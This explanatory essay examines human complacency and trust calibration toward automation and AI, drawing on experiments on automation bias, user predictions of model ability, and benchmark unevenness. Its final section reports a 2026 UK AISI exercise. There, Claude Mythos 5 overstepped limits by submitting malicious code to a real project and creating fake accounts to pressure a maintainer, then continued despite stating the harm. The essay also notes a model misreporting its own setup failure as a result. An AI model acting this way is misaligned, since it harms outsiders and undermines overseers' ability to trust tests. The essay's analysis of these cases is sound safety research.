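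The routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and 56.25% throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

| Routine's reliability | Missed malfunctions that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Constant, high or low | 33% |
| Switching every ten minutes | 82% |

The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the routine's failures very efficiently, and changes in its reliability made no difference. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

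Average reliability was about 72% in both rows of the table, so the difference came from how steady the routine was, not from how good it was. People whose routine gets noticeably worse every 20 minutes keep seeing that it can fail. Writers often cite this experiment as proof that a good record breeds neglect, but the constant group includes people whose routine missed seven of every 16 malfunctions.

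The size of the effect still matters for anyone who counts on a human backup. If the routine misses 12.5% of malfunctions and the operator catches 82% of those, about 2% of all malfunctions go undetected. If the operator catches only 33%, about 8% do.

### When failures become rare

Real cockpit equipment doesn't miss one malfunction in eight, so Bailey and Scerbo tested more realistic levels of reliability in two studies. They are reported in Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, and in Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants again flew by hand while monitoring simulated aircraft displays for failures. As reliability rose, their trust rose and their monitoring got worse, and at realistic levels it was severely impaired. These studies provide direct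 evidence on good records, which the 1993 comparison does not.

Participants got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. They also did worse on displays that took more thought to interpret. One study included a single automation failure in three sessions, which is closer to what a pilot faces. Such a test yields only one hit or miss per person, so it provides little evidence about any individual and can detect only fairly large differences between groups.

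Bailey also found that operators who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall. However, the evidence on individual differences is too inconsistent to support choosing operators by questionnaire. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reports that in an earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who scored high on a scale of proneness to complacency caught 53.4% of the failures of a constant routine, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives a conflicting account of that experiment.

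### Why a better record lowers the chance of catching the next error

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, largely because they gave up on each image sooner. They had no automated help, so trust in automation can't be the whole explanation for complacency. Rarity alone makes people worse at finding things, so as a machine becomes more reliable and its errors rarer, its operators may miss a larger share of them.

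Less checking also distorts the record that justifies it. Let q be the share of cases on which the machine is wrong, and c the share of those errors that the operator catches. If errors come to light only when the operator catches them, the operator sees an error rate of

q × c

If a machine is wrong on 4% of cases and its operator catches a third of the errors, it appears to be wrong on about 1.3%. The operator then has a reason to check even less and catches a smaller share of the errors, which makes the machine's record look better still. The apparent error rate can't fall far below the true one for a driverless car, because a crash is hard to overlook, but it could for a system that summarises documents, since a wrong summary may cause no visible trouble for months.

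In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. The cases that reach the operator are then rare and hard, and the operator has had less practice on ordinary ones. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this loss of practice can quickly matter. At four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

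### When checking less is the right choice

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were calling operators complacent too freely. To do so, they wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Their main point was that an operator with several instruments can't watch all of them all the time, and should look less often at those that seldom need it. Even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy requires.

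A simple version of that strategy compares costs. Let p be the chance that the machine has just made an error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and k the cost of a check, including the other work it interrupts. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth making when

p × L > k

A better record lowers p, so it should lead to fewer checks, but the relevant p is the one for the case at hand. The system described earlier is right on 97% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar cases make up 2% of the work. If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile when p is above 5%. The system's overall error rate is 3.9%, so an operator who goes by that figure will never check anything. Over 1,000 cases, in units of one check, the costs are as follows.

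| Policy | Checks | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check nothing | 0 | 39.4 | 788 |
| Check only unfamiliar cases | 20 | 29.4 | 608 |

The operator is right to relax, because checking nothing is better than checking everything, but wrong to relax equally on every type of case. An operator who checks only unfamiliar cases still misses three quarters of the errors, and an investigator who looked only at those misses might well call the operator complacent.

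*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* calculates the best way to divide attention in flight simulations of this kind and applies the result to earlier data. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so high reliability did not justify less monitoring. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less so. Their poor monitoring at the start may just mean that they were still learning how to combine three tasks.

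Complacency is easier to recognise when someone treats a very short record as proof. In May 2015, track workers near Doncaster had a near miss with a train while working with the line open. According to the investigation that Aerossurance describes, they had earlier walked back from the site safely with trains running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. One safe walk was very little evidence that the next would be safe, and they could have been killed if they were wrong.

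### Trust that fits the machine

Whether an operator checks too little depends on how well their trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See define trust, whether in a person or a machine, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because switching it on takes too long, and a busy operator may rely on a machine without trusting it much.

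Their account distinguishes calibrated trust, overtrust and distrust. Calibration, which for forecasts concerns stated probabilities, here means the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this capability, and it leads people to use the machine where they shouldn't. Distrust is trust that falls short of it. Some paper mill operators, for example, lost much of the benefit of automated controllers because they rejected them.

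Resolution is how much an operator's trust varies with a machine's capability. If a machine's accuracy ranges from 50% to 97% across its uses, but an operator's confidence in it ranges only from 90% to 95%, resolution is poor. The operator may correctly rank the uses from best to worst and still rely on the machine almost equally in all of them.

Specificity is how closely an operator's trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the operator trusts each function or mode according to how well it works. With low functional specificity, the operator has one level of trust for the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including those caused by a new situation rather than a fault in the machine.

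The switching routine in the 1993 experiment shows why calibration isn't enough. An operator who trusted it 72% throughout would have been calibrated on average, but too trusting in half of the ten-minute blocks and not trusting enough in the other half. Similarly, a nurse could have trusted Epic's first sepsis alarm the right amount overall and still been badly wrong about patients nobody had treated yet.

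The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See cite, was a failure of temporal specificity. The ship's navigation system had worked well while it received satellite signals. After the antenna cable came loose, the system estimated the ship's position from speed and heading instead, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. The crew kept trusting the system based on its record with satellite signals, which it was no longer receiving.

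Lee and See describe three kinds of information that operators need to adjust their trust in a machine. Performance is its track record, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. In a situation that the track record doesn't cover, process and purpose may be the only information an operator has. An officer on the Royal Majesty who knew that the system needed a satellite signal, and saw that it had none, would not have needed to see the system fail before distrusting it.

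### Radiologists and a made-up AI

The flight simulations mostly involved people with little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested whether trained professionals do better in their own field. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the supposed system a short but perfect record. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

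| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which had only five readers, got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how many of these images a radiologist would have read correctly alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital should accept from a real product, which makes the result more troubling in one respect, because the readers had 12 chances to become suspicious.

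This kind of error is called automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are as prone to it as novices, that training and instructions don't prevent it, and that it depends on some of the same attentional processes as complacency. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan supports the point about training. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still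 have reduced the bias.

None of this means that a radiologist does worse with AI than without it. Let r be the share of cases on which the machine is right. Using the figures for inexperienced readers, their accuracy with its help is

r × 79.7% + (1 − r) × 19.8%

If we assume such a reader would be right 60% of the time alone, the machine's help improves average accuracy once r exceeds about 67%, as it easily does for a good system. The reader can therefore miss most of the machine's errors and still be more accurate overall, with the harm concentrated in the cases where the machine is wrong.

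The Swedish MASAI trial shows the gain in practice. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening in which an AI system's risk rating determined whether one radiologist or two read each image. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and required 44% fewer readings. Results from 2026 showed that cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The policy was to give less attention to images that the AI rated low risk, and patients seem to have been no worse off. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how often a single reader would have caught a cancer in an image that the AI had rated low risk.

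### Following a robot that has already failed

People don't always check a machine more closely after seeing it fail. In a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, participants watched a robot guide lose its way and admit its mistakes. When fire broke out in the simulated building, nearly three in five still followed it into danger (Turlock Journal, *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, 2026). A Korean article about what appears to be the same experiment puts the share at 59% and adds that these participants passed an emergency exit while following the robot's guidance (홍, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, 2026).

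The figure doesn't by itself show that the robot's errors had no effect, because more people might have followed a robot that had made none. People may also behave less carefully when the flames are virtual. An older experiment addresses both doubts, though on a small scale. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a real corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, including the half who had seen the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

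Yet Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes mistakes, especially an expressive one. Distinguishing trust from reliance can reconcile the results. Someone in a smoke-filled building may distrust the robot and still follow it, because there is little time to think and the robot at least seems to know where it is going. Participants may also have guessed that a robot that is bad at guiding ordinary tours could still have a reliable emergency plan. People often make such guesses about untried tasks from very little evidence.

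People also misjudge how much they rely on a machine. In an Anthropic study described in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026), 86% of participants followed the advice of the company's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Operators may therefore be sincere but wrong when they tell an employer that they still check the machine. The employer would learn more by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the operators catch.

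Bad advice can even raise confidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026) reports that, across five experiments with 3,132 participants, people with advice from an AI that was regularly wrong gave the right answer a third as often and were more than twice as sure of themselves. Few people remember such details, so most had little knowledge of their own to weigh against a confident answer. People can't judge an AI by its bad record if they never learn which answers were wrong, and an operator who feels certain has no reason to check.

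## How people guess what an AI can do on a new task

The operators in those experiments had seen the machine do the job they relied on it for. People who use a general-purpose language model often have less evidence, because the model will attempt almost anything and they have seen it do only a few things. A shopkeeper who has found its answers about tax useful may wonder whether it can also check a lease, but has only those answers to judge by.

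### What people learn from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. It takes two questions and a model's answer to one of them, and returns the probability a person assigns to the model answering the other correctly.

To measure it, they ran online surveys with questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. The tasks ranged from high school chemistry to keeping track of footballers who swap positions. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to get a certain question right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The surveys didn't name the model.

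For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and asked mostly about those. They collected 18,972 examples in all. On pairs held back for testing, BERT predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the AI's answer was right. People's guesses therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

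People changed their beliefs about what a model could do more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This seems to be partly because of how hard the questions look. People are unlikely to think a model is better at chemistry because it answered a simple question about colours correctly, but they are more likely to change their view of its chemistry ability if it gets that question wrong.

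Using someone's past answers to predict how they will do on a new question is sensible, since a person who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one too. It works less well for a language model. In a small additional survey, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from people and models to chemistry and logic questions, without telling participants which were which. When participants were more confident that a person would get the next question right, that person more often did. For models, the link between participants' confidence and the model's accuracy was less clear.

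Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied the same habit in *Human Learning about AI*. Their participants treated an AI's failures on tasks people find easy, and its successes on tasks people find hard, as strong evidence about its overall ability. Both inferences can mislead because tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Llama-2 70B, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two scenarios described a clearly wrong act.

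### Whether a stronger model can do worse

A benchmark uses the same questions for every model. In ordinary use people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write a model's accuracy in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f), taken over all questions x

Here h(x | f) is the share of model f's work that consists of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model answers more questions correctly, but it may also lead people to ask it questions that it can't answer.

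Suppose a basic model can do only arithmetic, while an advanced model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but oddly not single-variable calculus. The advanced model is at least as good on every question. A user who sees the basic model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Another user sees the advanced model solve a multivariable problem, gives it equal numbers of questions from all three subjects, and gets wrong answers to a third of them.

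Vafa and colleagues prove that a weaker model can outperform a better one on the questions users give them. The proof applies to any two models where one is at least as good on every question, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. It assumes that the user gives the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

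To look for the effect in real models, the researchers compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the answers of eight language models. Let b be the predicted belief that a model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for each question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The first part rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The weight α reflects how serious a wrong answer is. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever its chance of being right seems to be above 50%, and with α = 99, it suits one who requires a 99% chance. The researchers divided each model's total by its highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. These are four of the eight results.

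| Model | User requires 50% | User requires 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of all eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted much more than right ones. This is probably because people's predicted beliefs about a model depend on whether its earlier answer was right. The more earlier questions a model gets right, the more people are predicted to trust it, including on later questions that it gets wrong.

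However, the gap in the last column is very small, and the score leaves out how often each model is wrong. With α = 99, the score after the division is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong, roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. Suppose Alpaca gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and GPT-4 gets 250 wrong (invented figures). If people accept each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it, they will accept about 366 wrong answers from Alpaca and 155 from GPT-4. People were no better at spotting GPT-4's failures than a weaker model's, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm on the same questions.

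### Errors that people can predict

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what people learn about a model from seeing many of its answers over time. They define a model's error boundary as the division between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Users who know this boundary can accept the model's advice when it is right and do the work themselves when it is wrong.

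The researchers turned this into a game about a factory line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to mark each object as defective, and the player could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the correct answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing, so accepting pays only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. Because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

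Under these payoffs, a player can earn more with a less accurate model if its errors are predictable. Suppose one version of Marvin is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. The best policy is to accept every recommendation, which earns an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 cents per object. Another version is right only 85% of the time, but it is wrong about every small circle and nothing else. A player who knows this computes the small circles and accepts the rest, earning an average of 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents per object. If the player has to accept five bad recommendations before working out the pattern, that costs 80 cents, but the less accurate version still earns more in total after 58 objects.

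Bansal and colleagues varied how hard it was to learn when Marvin, the AI, made errors. Players earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when two combinations did. They also earned less when the objects had more features. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that it was wrong about all small circles.

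Random errors were a bigger obstacle. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on the rest, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

The researchers conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to predict. They inferred this from their results and did not test it by comparing such models directly. Their players also had an easier task than most users, because they learned the right answer every time and saw only a few simple features. The researchers removed the worst-performing quarter of players to screen out people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

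### When the inputs shift

Many users never find out whether a model's answer was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without performance figures judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. But those cases tend to be familiar ones, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how well the model will handle the unusual cases where people most want help.

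*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on covariate shift in which participants relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases than for cases like those in its training data. One possible reason is that the out-of-distribution cases were also unfamiliar to the participants, who may have trusted their own judgement even less.

Warnings helped somewhat. People relied on the model less for out-of-distribution cases after learning that its accuracy might differ between kinds of data. Letting them explore charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help, although the charts contained more information. In a 2022 experiment, the same researchers found that some short tutorials about machine learning reduced over-reliance on the model for out-of-distribution cases among people who were good at the task themselves. The other participants,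 who were less able to notice a bad recommendation on their own, did not change how much they relied on it.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The best-known test with professionals is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, only some of whom could use GPT-4. The frontier in the title is the limit of what a model can do. It is jagged because a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person.

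In one part of the experiment, consultants worked on 18 tasks within GPT-4's ability, such as proposing and marketing new products for a shoe company. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. The other part was a single business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet provided seemed complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes.

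| Consultants working on the business case | Correct |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70% |
| With GPT-4 and a short training session on using it | 60% |

The training session taught consultants how to write good instructions for GPT-4 but not how to recognize tasks it can't do. It may have led them to use or trust GPT-4 more on a task where doing either was a mistake. GPT-4 also made their recommendations more persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager would have had little warning of an error.

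The researchers chose the business case for its difficulty, so the experiment shows how much worse consultants can do with the model on a task beyond its ability, but not how often they face such tasks. A firm whose work is nearly all within the model's ability might still gain a lot overall. The experiment also included only one case of this kind, so it can't show whether consultants would have learned to recognise others like it.

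OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and current models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the consulting experiment or the survey by Vafa and colleagues with 2026 models. The closest evidence from 2025 is a randomised trial by METR, an evaluation group, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use the tools. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is more relevant, because the programmers were still wrong after weeks of doing the tasks themselves.

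### Level on average, far apart on a task

The old findings are more likely to apply to current models if those models are still uneven, and several tests from autumn 2026 suggest that they are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose a model by its overall score would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

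Epoch AI also tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research. Graders check each result against the criteria they would use to judge an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. By November both models had successors, which again scored about the same on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work, while GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged only 65%.

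The 17-point gap is based on a small number of tasks from one organisation. The October round had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two tasks could account for much of the difference. The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues describe this as a flaw in the setup. A client who had seen only Astra's work in mathematics would hardly have expected this mistake.

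AI performance is also uneven on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they got every attempt at all four variants right in only 85.8% of the groups. The best result on this consistency measure was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that trailed by 17 points in Epoch's work.

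These figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and chose those where a failure would seem absurd. They were again selecting by outcome, though the models that failed were mostly not the ones now at the top. The exam is better evidence that a model can answer a question correctly and later get the same question or a close variant wrong.

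Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on prompts that required it than on text and symbols. By Bansal and colleagues' argument, this pattern is fairly good news for users, because anybody can recognise beforehand when a question depends on looking closely at a picture.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they called it "bad at" software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consulting experiment, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

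### Learning which cases to trust

Across the experiments, people judge what a model can do on a new task from what they have seen it do, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it as a whole. But they often group tasks by how similar or difficult the tasks seem to a person, and the model's errors may follow a different pattern. The experiments also consistently show that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well people and models do together. The results are more mixed on whether practice corrects people's guesses.

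Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study how confident errors affect trust. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look them up. After ten ordinary rounds, some participants saw five confident but wrong answers. From then on, they bet less than a group that never saw such errors, even though the AI's confidence was informative again. In the last 20 of the 60 rounds, they judged the answers almost as well as the other group (90% correct, against 92%) but still bet less (5.3 cents on average, against 6.8).

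In another version of the game, the AI made confident errors in only one subject, either mathematics or trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Participants learned to trust the AI less in the subject with the errors, but more than half of the lost trust carried over to the other subject. Dhuliawala and colleagues labelled each question by subject and revealed every outcome, so people should find it harder to learn this distinction in ordinary use.

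People can learn from experience which types of case an AI gets wrong if the errors follow a simple pattern and they soon find out which answers were wrong. Bansal's players learned this when the errors stayed within one recognisable group of objects. METR's programmers had plenty of practice with AI but couldn't see how long each task would have taken without it, and they misjudged its effect on their speed.

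Even accurate knowledge of what a model can do may become outdated, because companies keep replacing their models. In an earlier study, Bansal and colleagues found that updating to a more accurate model can make a human-AI team perform worse if the new model makes errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. They recommend that developers penalise such new errors in training. A simpler precaution for users is to keep a set of past tasks with known answers, sorted by type, and test the new model on them before relying on it.

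## Safety tests and conduct outside them

Developers and governments test AI models for misconduct as well as ability. They give a model chances to lie, cheat or break rules, and count how often it does. If the model has a good record, people then rely on it in situations that the tests didn't include. This is riskier than relying on a weather model's record, because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, and because an opponent may search for cases where the model fails.

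### A hacking exercise that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving their systems. They had been running an exercise in which models try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

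AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 actions against real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

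### What earlier tests had measured

Little in the model's record suggested a rate of one run in five. In the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of resistance to hidden instructions planted by attackers. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that AISI's own tests had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Even so, Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI had never seen a model deceive a real person so severely without prompting.

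The exercise differed from the earlier tests in several ways. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI told Cyber Daily that, for models trained to act as intended, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". The instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended route. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed, and Anthropic said that succeeding within the rules was very difficult or impossible.

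After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises of this kind (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although the two models had looked much alike on the earlier tests taken together. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because in 153 of its 200 runs Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it can handle before the exercise was over.

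### Replaying the attack

One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it believed it was in a fictional test. In August, AISI did not yet know to what extent the model had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both investigated by replaying the run. They started the model partway through its own transcript, changed parts of the transcript, and watched what it did next. The replays had no internet connection, so another AI model simulated responses from the outside world.

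In Anthropic's replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, similar information had almost no effect. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum".

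Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the task from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so by the zero-failure bound its chance of stopping was below about 11%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't be the whole explanation.

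### What the model said and what it did

At the same point in the task, the researchers also asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its rate of attack stayed the same. Testing its conduct by asking questions would therefore have produced a good answer without revealing what it was about to do.

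Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to test this. A simpler possibility is that asking a model about harm makes it consider harm, which it might not otherwise do. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Anthropic's early replays fit this explanation, since a note about harm prevented most attacks when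 it came before the model had committed itself, but the late replays don't, because the model continued despite having the same information.

When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. Its most common bad argument, in 90% of its answers, was that the maintainer must be a planted AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers have such a file. In 12% of answers it cited the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although it was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and note that less capable Anthropic models did it less, so lack of ability doesn't explain it.

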